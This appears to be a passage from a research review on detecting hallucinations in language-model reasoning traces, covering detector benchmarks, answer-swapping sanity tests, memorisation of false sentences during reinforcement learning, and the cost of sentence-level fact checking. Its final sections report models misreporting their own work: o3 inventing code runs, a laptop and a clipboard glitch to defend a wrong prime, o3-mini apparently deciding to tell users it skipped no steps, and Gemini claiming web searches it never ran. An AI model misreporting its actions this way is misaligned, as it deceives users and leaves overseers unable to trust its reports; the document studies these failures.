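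On ProcessBench, the mathematics set used to test reviewers, the teacher had an AUC of 91.0% for individual steps and the student had 75.0%. The student correctly identified the first error in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token. The student did much better on two of the other three datasets, with first-error accuracy above 92%.

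A larger problem is that the student doesn't transfer between language models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same model, its AUC was about 94%. When they tested it on a different model, its AUC was between 33% and 59%, so in some cases reversing its scores would have improved the result. The teacher's AUC stayed above 90% throughout. This suggests that the errors leave a common pattern in the activations, but so far only a detector that already has the labels can find it reliably.

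The pattern also fades after the first error. In the teacher's representation of the data, 84% of first errors lay outside the normal range of correct steps, but only 41% of the steps after them did. Some of this gap is probably because the teacher's directions were chosen largely to bring out first errors. Still, the gap fits the idea that a model reasoning from a false claim looks much like a model reasoning from a true one.

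The paper proves that the method will find the first error under certain assumptions, but the guarantee weakens with each correct step before that error, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If that chance is 1% per step, the bound allows for a false alarm in up to 9% of traces when the first error is at step 10, and up to 59% when it is at step 60.

### Comparing several attempts at the same question

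RACE, by Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, works from text and doesn't need the model's activations. It takes the model's main response and five more attempts at the same question. A small model condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how far the main reasoning contradicts the reasoning in the other attempts
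- how much the answers vary
- how unlikely the sampled answers are, given the main reasoning
- what share of the names and other entities in the full trace is missing from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation

In one example, the question is where a multinational founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four attempts give New York as the answer, but one bases this on Smith Barney, another on a firm it calls Smith & Nance, and the third on Ogilvy. A detector that compared only the answers would find agreement, while one that also compares the reasoning might detect a problem.

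RACE beat the best answer-only methods in most tests, usually by a few points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, its AUC across seven reasoning models was 77% to 81%, compared with 74% to 78% for SINdex, which measures disagreement between answers. RACE did worse when it used the full traces instead of the condensed ones, which suggests that false starts in long traces make hallucinations harder to detect. The speculation score was close to chance on its own, at 51% to 57%.

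Wang and colleagues had another model decide which responses were hallucinated by comparing each final answer with the correct one. The New York response counts as a hallucination because New York is wrong. If New York had been the right answer, the same invented company history would have counted as free of hallucination.

### Written reasoning hides some of the cues

Reasoning can also make wrong answers harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested common detectors on chat models and reasoning models under several prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. The prompts made hallucinations less frequent but also obscured the signals detectors use and made various detection methods less effective.

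A likely reason is that a model's confidence in an answer depends on the text before it. When a model answers directly, confidence split between several dates may be a sign that it hasn't learned the correct one. Once it has written a paragraph arguing for 1848, that date becomes the likely continuation even if the paragraph is wrong.

The RACE experiments partly support this. They include one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, with and without a step-by-step prompt. With the prompt, a detector based on token probabilities got worse on all four question sets, falling from 79.8% to 68.0% on TriviaQA. SelfCheckGPT, which checks sampled answers for contradictions, improved on all four, rising from 67.9% to 86.6% on TriviaQA. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt also changes which questions the model gets right. But it suggests that written reasoning makes low confidence harder to detect than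 disagreement between attempts.

### Changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone

If disagreement between answers is such a useful cue, a detector meant to evaluate reasoning may actually be using the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Both tests keep each trace's original label, so a trace that originally gave a wrong answer still counts as wrong.

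Suppose a model has to count the pencils in three boxes of four. In one trace, it multiplies 3 × 4 and answers 12. In another, it adds 3 + 4 and answers 7. FORCE changes the second trace's final answer to 12 but keeps "3 + 4 = 7". Adding is the wrong operation whatever the final answer, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should still rate the second trace as more suspicious than the first.

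Suppose two detectors are given four traces, two originally right and two originally wrong. Detector A uses only the final answers, and detector B uses only the reasoning.

| | Right 1 | Right 2 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100% |
| A, after FORCE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| B, original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 75% |
| B, after FORCE | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 75% |

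On ordinary traces A looks like the better detector. Its fall to 50% reveals that all of its success came from the stated answers.

Neither test is conclusive on its own. FORCE creates a mismatch between reasoning and answer only in traces that were originally wrong, so a detector could do well by flagging any trace that arrives at 7 and then announces 12, without identifying which number is correct. REMOVE deletes the announcement but can leave the answer in the last calculation, as in "3 + 4 = 7". It therefore makes sense to require a detector to perform well on both tests.

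### What was left of the scores

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested seven existing detectors on ten sampled traces per question, from five models. The questions covered maths, science, causal claims, and tracking objects that people swap, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. The paper plots the detectors' original scores without giving exact values, so the table gives their averages after each change.

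| Detector | What it uses | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | How often the same answer recurs | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Semantic negentropy | How many different meanings there are | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Similarity of meaning | 52.6% | 57.4% |
| RACE | Reasoning and answers | 53.1% | 59.7% |
| Non-contradiction probability | Contradictions between responses | 54.6% | 54.8% |
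| Cosine similarity | Similarity of meaning | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| BERTScore consistency | Similarity of wording in context | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| TRACT | Style and vocabulary of the reasoning | 67.2% | 68.0% |

All seven end up fairly close to chance. For exact-match repetition this is guaranteed, because FORCE makes every answer the same.

The results for RACE are more interesting because it was designed to take reasoning into account. On science questions with Gemma-3-27B, its AUC was 24.3% under FORCE and 59.0% under REMOVE. An AUC of 24.3% means that RACE usually rated the originally correct traces as more suspicious. On object tracking with Nemotron-30B, the AUCs were 27.6% and 76.2%. These results may be partly because RACE uses the answer when it condenses each trace. After FORCE, it has to extract steps leading to 12 from a trace that leads to 7, so a new answer can change all four scores.

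The detectors' developers don't seem to have published a reply, but they would have a reasonable defence. Wang and colleagues state their task as deciding whether the main answer contains a factual hallucination. Agreement between answers is good evidence for that purpose in normal use, where nobody swaps the answer first. The tests count against the stronger claim that a high score shows a detector is evaluating the reasoning.

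They also cover only detectors that work from text. FORCE would be a poor test of the streaming detector because the model processes text from left to right, so changing the answer after a trace can't alter the trace's activations. The detector's score would stay the same even though the labels it learned from depended on the answer.

### What TRACT measures

TRACT is Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, and it is deliberately simple. It counts surface features of the ten traces, mainly:

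- whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more frequent
- how long the steps are and how much their length varies
- how much vocabulary the traces share in the middle and at the end

It also counts question marks, colons and repeated names. It doesn't use another language model, and it ignores steps that announce the answer.

Its AUC averaged 69.6% on the original traces, 67.2% under FORCE and 68.0% under REMOVE, but some individual drops were larger. On maths problems, its AUC fell from 81.3% to 69.4% under FORCE with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 76.4% to 62.7% under REMOVE with Nemotron-30B. Its scores on object tracking and causal claims didn't change at all, as one would expect from a detector that discards the answer first. The changes in maths and science suggest that its filter missed some of the announcements.

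TRACT does better than the other detectors when the answer is unavailable, but it can't tell whether a statement is true. "3 + 4 = 7" contains no hedging, and ten traces that all make the same mistake still share much of their vocabulary. TRACT may be measuring how hard a question is, since hard questions probably produce both more wandering and more wrong answers. It also treats growing doubt as a bad sign, but von Recum and colleagues found that doubt can help a model recover from an error.

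Answer cues are worth keeping for catching wrong answers. On unmodified traces, adding one of the existing detectors to TRACT raised its average AUC by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. Exact-match repetition was among the detectors that helped most consistently. With Nemotron-30B on object tracking, adding it raised the AUC from 84.1% to 97.2%.

### False reasoning behind a right answer

TRACT has the same limitation as most of the detectors it outperformed, because its labels also come from the original final answers. So the sanity checks can reveal that a detector relies on the answer, but they can't measure how well any detector finds false reasoning. Zollicoffer and colleagues partly accept this, describing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Newer work still takes its labels from final answers. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) filters out unhelpful reasoning steps before detection,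 but defines its goal as predicting whether the final answer is truthful.

Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 traces end in a wrong answer and 600 in a right one. All 400 traces with wrong answers contain a false step, and so do 150 of those with right answers. A detector that perfectly predicts wrong answers has an AUC of 100%, but it misses 150 of the 550 traces with false reasoning. If its developers improved it to flag those 150 too, its measured performance would fall.

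The number 150 is hypothetical, but such traces exist. Heyman and Zylberberg found many graph-colouring responses that invented an edge and still avoided the wrong answer. The Descartes trace is another example.

A fairer test would use only traces with right answers and measure whether a detector can separate those with false steps from those without. The detector then couldn't rely on whether the final answer was right. Lu and colleagues' data already include sentence labels for such traces, but their published results don't report them separately. Claude's labels might not be accurate enough for this test, because Claude had the answer key when it made them and could have been more lenient with traces that reached the right answer. People, or a reviewer that hasn't seen the answer key, would have to recheck the sentences.

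## Checking every sentence, and what training does with the false ones

A false sentence in a trace can matter even when the final answer is right, because outcome-based training rewards the sentence along with the answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that models learn such sentences to a modest but consistent extent, even when the trace retracts the false claim a line later.

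### Rewarding a false sentence

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of about 3,600 questions. One set came from TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia, and the other from QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. The models had already been trained on the QuALITY texts and had to answer from memory, given only a title and an author.

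The training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, a right attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one in its group and about 0.4 if it is one of seven. Training therefore reinforces a false sentence about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only right attempt as when it appears in one of seven.

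To measure what the models learned, the researchers took one false statement from a right-answer attempt at each question and turned it into a quiz question with four options. The false statement counted as the "correct" choice. If a trace placed Mount Everest in Arizona, for example, the quiz would ask where Mount Everest is. They gave the quiz to versions of the model saved before and during training, and calculated a memorisation score for each false statement h:

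m(h) = average quiz score on h after the update that rewarded it − quiz score on h just before that update

A model that picked 40 of 100 false statements before the updates that rewarded them, and an average of 44 afterwards, would score 4 points. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer attempts | +5.66 | +4.01 |
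| Questions outside the training set | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Wrong-answer attempts | −0.17 | −1.98 |

The difference between right-answer and wrong-answer attempts is good evidence that the reward causes the effect. Both kinds of attempt contain the models' own false statements, but only those in rewarded attempts became clearly more attractive. The effect was also stronger on harder questions, as the advantage calculation would predict. It persisted with a different training algorithm, with an added penalty for drifting from the original model, and after a second pass through the training questions.

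On TriviaQA, Atmakuru and Goyal also compared false statements the model withdrew with ones it left standing. The scores differed by no more than 0.18 points for any model. In a hand check, 87% of the "withdrawn" labels and 91% of the "left standing" labels were right. Labeling errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth, so they can't explain the result. Anyone training a model on a trace has a reason to count withdrawn guesses, even though someone reading it for its conclusions can reasonably ignore them.

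The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Before the rewarded updates, the models already chose the false QuALITY statements 61% to 80% of the time, partly because the quiz didn't offer a true answer. Of 200 TriviaQA quiz questions that the researchers checked by hand, 39 offered a true answer. In that very small sample, the change during training was large, with choices of the true answer falling from 27 to 15 and choices of the false statement rising from 8 to 14.

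Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a statement in a quiz is also different from volunteering it, so they measured how likely the models were to generate each false statement after the original question. This likelihood also jumped after the rewarded update. When the quiz offered "none of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the update. Their accuracy on test questions still improved, by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA over two passes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

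### Three labels for a sentence

How much this matters depends on how many false sentences the rewarded traces contain. For each model, the researchers sampled 200 attempts with correct answers from each question set. A small OpenAI model split each trace into sentences and labelled each one as hallucinated, not hallucinated, or without factual content (such as "Let me think"). For QuALITY, it could compare the sentences with the original story. For TriviaQA, it had no source text, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training, because a web search for every sentence would have cost too much.

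The labelling model marked 44% to 55% of the QuALITY sentences as hallucinated, depending on the model that wrote them, and 27% to 46% of the TriviaQA sentences. These rates are surprisingly high for traces with right answers, but they are hard to interpret without some context.

The traces were short. QuALITY traces averaged two or three sentences, so a rate of 50% can mean one false sentence out of two, while TriviaQA traces averaged about 9 to 13. The sample also left out questions that the model got right on all eight attempts, and including them would probably lower the rates. The paper doesn't specify whether the total includes sentences without factual content, and counting them would also lower the rates.

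The accuracy of the TriviaQA labels is also uncertain. One of the researchers checked 200 statements that the pipeline had labeled false and found that 98% of them were false. But those statements had already been checked with a web search, and the sentence labels had not.

A published trace about Niagara Falls illustrates how hard labelling is without a search. The question is which island separates the two largest waterfalls. The trace starts with the wrong pair of waterfalls, corrects the mistake, and reaches the right answer, Goat Island. It also includes a "Niagara National Forests", which doesn't exist, and a Niagara Falls Suspension Bridge that leads to the island. The real bridge of that name crossed the gorge to Canada. A labelling model that hasn't learned this could easily fail to flag the sentence about the bridge, and training would then reward that sentence.

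### The price of checking everything

R1's class-diagram traces average 4,800 tokens, or about 190 sentences at 25 tokens per sentence. With one check per sentence, 1,000 such traces would require about 190,000 checks.

The TriviaQA quiz allows a rough estimate of the price. Each set of quiz questions cost about $35 to make and had about 750 questions on average. The researchers ran web checks on three claims per question, so a claim cost about 1.6 cents. At that price, 190,000 checks would cost about $3,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the $35 also paid for finding the claims and writing the quiz, and some of it went on traces that the researchers later discarded.

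Many research groups could afford $3,000 for a single evaluation. Checking sentences during training costs much more, because a developer who wanted to reward only true sentences would have to check every attempt. With 3,600 questions, eight attempts at each and 190 sentences per attempt, one pass takes about 5.5 million checks and costs about $85,000.

Skipping sentences without factual content and checking repeated claims only once both reduce the number of checks. But a single sentence can contain several claims that each need checking, and a sentence like "It replaced no earlier document" is useless as a search query until someone works out what "it" refers to. Labelling a whole trace in one request, as Atmakuru and Goyal did, takes much less work, but the judges on DeltaBench became less reliable as traces got longer.

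### What a sample would miss

Checking 10 random sentences from each of the 1,000 traces would take 10,000 checks, about 95% fewer than checking every sentence. That is plenty for measuring common errors. If 30% of sentences were false, the estimate would usually be within about one percentage point of the true rate, or somewhat further off if false sentences cluster in the same traces.

Checking a sample of sentences works less well for rare errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 traces each contain one invented drug dose. If a checker samples 10 of the 190 sentences in each trace, the sample has about a 5% chance of including the dose in any one of those 20 traces. On average, the checker would find one of the 20 doses, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

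The same 10,000 checks could instead cover about 53 complete traces. This would find about as many of the invented doses on average but estimate the overall rate less precisely. It would let the checker see whether later steps reused a false claim or the model withdrew it, which can't be seen from scattered sentences. It would also give a direct estimate of how many traces contain at least one false sentence.

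A third option is to check only the claims that look suspicious. For the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-4.1-mini picked three likely hallucinations from each trace, and only those were checked by web search. This is an efficient way to collect false statements, but it can't measure how common they are. It also misses false claims that GPT-4.1-mini rates as true. These probably include popular misconceptions, because GPT-4.1-mini and the model that wrote the trace may have learned them from similar text.

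### Claims that nobody can settle

Even searching for every claim would leave some neither confirmed nor refuted. How a study treats these claims can affect its hallucination rate more than anything the model does.

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared single models with groups of cooperating copies of the same model. They switched the models' reasoning modes off, so they studied the written rationales that accompany answers, not reasoning traces. Their way of checking claims would work on traces too, though. For medical exam questions it has four steps:

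1. A judge model splits the rationale into claims that each state a single fact.
2. It compares each claim with the case, the answer options and an explanation of the correct answer written by a person. It then labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
3. For each unverifiable claim, a search program retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 346,691 passages of medical reference text, and the judge tries again.
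4. A claim that either source refutes counts as a "factual contradiction". A claim that neither source can settle counts as a "factual fabrication".

The collection is fixed and the judge ran on the researchers' own computers, so there was no search fee for each claim.

For GPT-5.4-mini working alone, an average of 4.2% of the claims in a rationale were contradictions and 11.0% were fabrications. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the figures were 5.6% and 14.7%. In both cases, fabrications make up more than 70% of the measured hallucination, and nobody has shown those claims to be false. One example in the paper is the claim that something is "seen in roughly 12% of such presentations". A model might have invented that number, or it might have learned it from a journal article outside the collection. Adding the article would lower the hallucination rate without any change in the model. Jang et al.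 acknowledge this, calling the fabrication rate an upper bound and less reliable than the contradiction rate.

Jang and colleagues also found a case where the conclusion depends on how unsettled claims are counted. In one of their group systems, three copies of a model act as specialists and a moderator combines their views. With DeepSeek, this system produced fewer contradictions than the single model (4.9% versus 5.6%) but more fabrications (17.4% versus 14.7%). The group looks better if only contradictions count, and worse if both do.

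Other studies count unverifiable claims as either true or false. Atmakuru and Goyal's web check counts them as true, which suits a study that needs definite falsehoods for a quiz. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) told their checker to call a fact incorrect if a search found no evidence for it. The table applies each approach to an invented trace with 20 claims, of which a search confirms 14, refutes 1 and finds nothing on 5.

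| Treatment of the 5 unsettled claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as true | 5% |
| Leave them out | 7% |
| Count them as false | 30% |
| Report them separately | 5% refuted, 25% unsettled |

Reporting them separately is safest and matches the "unknown" label that Yu and colleagues recommend. It probably matters most for long traces, where a model tends to generate many obscure details during recall.

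### Wrong facts and wrong answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether wrong facts in a trace are associated with wrong answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 2,000 short factual questions 100 times each, with half the questions from SimpleQA-Verified and half from EntityQuestions. Another model extracted the facts from every trace, leaving out any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each fact with a web search. The researchers called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They discarded traces without facts and traces with facts that the checker couldn't judge.

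On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Wrong facts are therefore associated with wrong answers, but a detector that relies on the final answer would tend to miss hallucinations in the traces that still led to the right one.

These figures show an association, but the wrong facts may not have caused the wrong answers. A question about an obscure singer is hard to answer, and the model is also likely to misremember other facts about the singer. The checker adds to this problem because it counts missing evidence as an error, and a search finds less evidence about obscure subjects.

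To control for question difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean ones and fitted a line, with a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that hallucinated traces are less accurate even on the same question. However, the accuracy of a question's clean traces is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten traces, and noise in that estimate pulls the fitted slope below 1 even when there is no real difference.

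Even a clear difference within questions wouldn't show what caused it. The model may lean towards a wrong answer early on and then produce facts to fit it. A trace with many facts also has more chances to include a wrong one, and it may be full of facts because the model was struggling. A better test would be to change one fact in a trace and let the model continue, as von Recum and colleagues did on problems that their models could already solve.

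The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a developer could choose between traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, choosing only traces that mention facts gave 30.2% accuracy, and requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same requirement raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.8%. These gains are far smaller than the gaps of 15 and 39 points between clean and hallucinated traces, so much of those gaps probably comes from differences between questions.

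### Traces chosen for their wrong answers

Researchers can save even more work by reading only the traces that end in a wrong answer. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, where four reasoning models had to work out what a Python program would print for a given input, or recognise that the input was invalid. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers, then annotated the traces behind the failures. They reasoned that a wrong output probably reflects a flaw in the reasoning.

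That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't cover the successful predictions. The models made 20,496 predictions, and the published counts add up to 1,716 failures, or about 8%. Nobody annotated the other 18,780 traces. If 10% of them contained an error, the successes would include more faulty traces than the failures do.

The selection also affects which kinds of error look common. Leaving aside invalid inputs, computation errors made up about 47% of the failures and "hallucination" about 2%. This is partly because the hallucination category is narrow, mainly covering invented numbers and runtime errors, but errors that change the output are also more likely to end up in the sample. A slip in a running total usually changes what the program prints, while a false remark about the history of a library function usually doesn't. If the traces contained 100 of each, and the slips spoiled the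 output 90% of the time and the remarks 10% of the time, the annotators would see 90 slips and 10 remarks.

Errors that a model corrects are missing for the same reason. A model that misreads a loop, notices and starts again will often predict the right output, in which case no one annotates its trace. Abdollahi and colleagues can therefore describe the mistakes behind failed predictions, but not how often the models make mistakes or recover from them.

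Adding a random sample of successful traces would fill much of this gap. If 10% of them contained errors, a sample of 400 would include about 40 faulty traces, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Code is also easier to check than most subjects, because a researcher can record the value of every variable as the program runs and compare it with the value in the trace. This would expose many false steps even when the final output is right.

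## Actions that o3 said it had taken

A *fabricated action* is an action that a model says it took but did not take. A researcher can check a statement like "I ran the program and it printed 12" using only a log of what the model did, whereas checking a date requires a source that gives the date. If the log contains no run, the model made up the action, even if the program would print 12.

Fabricated actions should be among the easiest hallucinations to confirm, because the checker doesn't need to know the subject. It is much harder to find out why a model makes them up, especially when the developer hides the reasoning trace. The best-known examples of fabricated actions come from OpenAI's o3.

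### A prime number that was divisible by 3

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tools and so couldn't run code. It published the results in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025).

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and, when challenged, claimed to have overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and produced the program's supposed output, including performance figures.

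The number was divisible by 3, which any working primality test would have caught. Instead of admitting that it had never run the code, o3 claimed first that it had mistyped the number, then that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch. It said the real prime could not be recovered because it had already closed the Python interpreter.

Only the original number is a mathematical mistake. The SymPy check, the typing error, the clipboard and the closed interpreter are invented events, and o3 used each of the last three to defend its previous claim. The error propagates from one reply to the next instead of within a trace.

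### 71 claims about a laptop

Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3. The prompts came from people and from AI investigators, which are language models instructed to probe another model. Transluce then searched the conversations with its tool Docent, which uses a language model to find passages that match a description.

Transluce counted 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. It also counted 352 instances in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

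The 7% figure comes from conversations in which the investigators chose subjects and follow-up questions that were likely to expose the behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how often o3 does this in ordinary use. Most users don't ask a chatbot what computer it has. Comparisons between models are more informative. Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented what they could do, and that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

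All these claims come from o3's replies, because OpenAI doesn't release the raw traces. When o3 claimed to have used SymPy, its trace may have contained an imaginary run of the program, a decision to mislead the user, or nothing about the program.

In Transluce's tests, every claim to have run code was false. But the released o3 has working tools, according to its system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. Its claims are harder to check because someone has to compare each one with the log.

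### What could cause it

Transluce suggested several causes, some of which apply to any language model and others mainly to OpenAI's reasoning models. An outsider could test some of these causes without seeing a trace.

| Possible cause | A test that doesn't need the trace |
|---|---|
| The user assumes the model can run code, and the model goes along with it | Ask the same question without that assumption |
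| The model had tools in training but not in the test | Give it a working tool and see if the false claims stop |
| Earlier reasoning is missing from later turns | Ask for the answer and the method in a single message |
| Graders in training rewarded claims they couldn't check | None that is conclusive, since it requires control over the training |
| Outcome-based training rewarded guesses but not admissions | The same |

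Ordinary hallucination was also on Transluce's list, but it is less an explanation than a name for what remains when the others fail.

A reasoning model writes a new trace for each reply, and OpenAI's models can't see the traces from earlier replies. If a user asks how o3 found a prime, o3 can see the prime but not the reasoning that produced it, so any account it gives is a reconstruction. It could say that it has no record, but a model trained to be helpful may produce a plausible method instead.

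Outcome-based training could encourage the same habit. OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their chains of thought. Suppose a problem requires code that the model can't run. If the model admits this, it never gets the reward for a correct answer, but if it imagines running the code, it gets the reward whenever its answer is right, even if that is only one time in ten. Training would then make the imaginary run more likely, and the model might describe it to users as real. This account is plausible, but Transluce could not test it by changing o3's training.

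### A factorisation in a single turn

Halstead and Westover used a prompt that helps to separate some of these causes. They gave OpenAI's models a short Python program that factorises 6,340,427 by trying each possible divisor in turn. They told the models to carry out every step exactly as written, then report whether they had skipped any.

The number is 1861 × 3407, so a correct run of the program would find a factor after testing 1,860 divisors. o3-mini almost always concluded that the number was prime, which proves that it hadn't followed the program correctly. It still often assured the user that it had skipped nothing.

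The calculation and the assurance were in the same reply, so the model still had access to its reasoning. Missing reasoning therefore can't explain these false claims, although it may well explain some of those in Transluce's longer conversations.

Halstead and Westover believe that o3-mini was lying. In their clearest example, the summary of its reasoning appears to show the model reaching an answer with a few quick checks, recognising that it has skipped steps, and then deciding to tell the user the opposite. They acknowledge that they picked this example because it was so blatant.

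Halstead and Westover also removed a comment in the program that said the test number was prime. Without it, o3-mini still concluded that the number was prime, but it was much less likely to claim that it had done an exhaustive search. They suggest that the comment made the model more confident in its answer, so a lie about the method seemed less likely to cause trouble.

They blame a stage of training in which a reward model scores the reply without access to the reasoning. The reward model can't detect whether the model used the method the user asked for, so a false claim to have used it can score as well as a true one. To test this, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which they understood to have skipped that stage. They ran each model about 30 times on each of five versions of the prompt.

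| | Admitted skipping steps | Claimed to have followed the program | Neither, or no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60 | 61 | 30 |
| o1 | 3 | 123 | 24 |

These totals come from their published counts, which don't match the much lower percentages in their text. The difference is large and in the direction they predicted. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Halstead and Westover mention that o1 may have had additional training. The difference also shrank to 22 false claims versus 28 when the prompt required a separate section on whether the model had followed instructions. So the wording of the prompt can matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

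### Lying or playing a part

The factorisation summary is the best evidence for deliberate deception, because the model seems to have had the truth available and stated the opposite. It comes close to meeting Yu and colleagues' standard, which requires evidence of goal-directed concealment. The change in behaviour when the comment was removed also supports this interpretation, since a strategic claim should depend on the circumstances. But this evidence comes from a summary, which may not match the trace. The counts for o1 and o1-preview add little, because they record false statements rather than what the model was trying to do.

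The alternative explanation is that the model is making up plausible details. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who use laptops and clipboards and sometimes close an interpreter too soon. For a model continuing a conversation in which a capable assistant explains its work, a laptop is a natural detail to add.

Some of o3's other claims to users, such as that it spent a weekend or an afternoon reading a document, fit this explanation better than they fit deception. Nobody would believe such a claim, and o3 would gain nothing if they did. A human assistant could honestly say the same thing.

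But a claim that serves no purpose in conversation may have raised the model's score in training. An automated grader given only the reply might score an answer higher for describing careful checking, even if the checking never happened. The model could learn to write such descriptions without aiming to fool a particular user. "Lying" and "playing a part" would then both be slightly wrong, because training would have selected the claim for its effect on a grader.

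Both explanations may be right about different cases. The factorisation looks more like deception, and the weekend of reading looks more like improvisation. The prime number could be either. When o3 blamed the clipboard, it may have been covering up a claim it could tell was false, or it may have taken its own earlier reply as fact and tried to reconcile it with the factor of 3. Transluce's transcripts can't show which. Experiments that change a model's training and then count its invented tool calls test the role of reward more directly.

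### Searches that Gemini didn't run

Some developers publish traces, or at least summaries, so researchers can look for fabricated actions in the reasoning itself. Qin, Yue and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did this in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models.

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each response. They gave it the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and had it answer a list of yes-or-no questions. One question was whether the reasoning contained a claim to have retrieved content from a live web search. Another was whether it contained a claim to have used other external tools, such as code execution. The researchers had left web search off, so any claim to have searched was false.

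They asked about each trace as a whole and looked for trends, rather than judging individual steps. Their early reading had convinced them that the relations between steps were very hard to interpret accurately, and they cite research in which people failed to identify those relations. Traces also varied a great deal when the same model answered the same question again. Asking about whole traces avoids many of the disagreements that arise in hand annotation, but it gives only per-trace figures.

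The table gives the share of traces that claimed a web search. Only some of the models accept images, which the location task requires.

| Model | Obscure facts | Word puzzles | Location of a photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4% | 4.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 2.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high effort) | 3.8% | 0% | not tested |
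| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.3% | 1.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The report's text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the location task as about 75%, but its table gives 64.8%. By either figure, most of the traces contained an invented search.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which the team added in a later version of the report, seems much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on obscure facts. But it answered each of those 39 questions only once, so its 10.3% is four traces. On photos it was almost as bad as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone who tested only the factual questions could easily conclude that Google had largely fixed the problem.

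Gemini invented searches when it had to look up an obscure fact or identify a place, tasks for which a person would have searched. It almost never did so on college course questions or on questions about where objects are in a picture. This pattern fits the idea of improvisation fairly well, but it also fits a model that is missing its tools, because a model that had a search tool during training would have used it on the same kinds of question.

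Traces with invented searches often ended in correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.6% of the factual questions wrong, and 40.4% of its traces included a claim to have searched. Even if every wrong answer came with an invented search, more than half of the invented searches would have come with correct answers. Training a detector on labels based only on final answers would not teach it to flag these traces.

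Length was also a poor predictor of claimed searches. The judge found needless repetition in 96.1% of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's traces on the factual questions and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only 1.3% of the Phi traces claimed a search. Part of this contrast may arise because Google provides only summaries of Gemini's reasoning. A summary leaves out repetition, and it could also turn "I should look this up" into a claim that a search was done.

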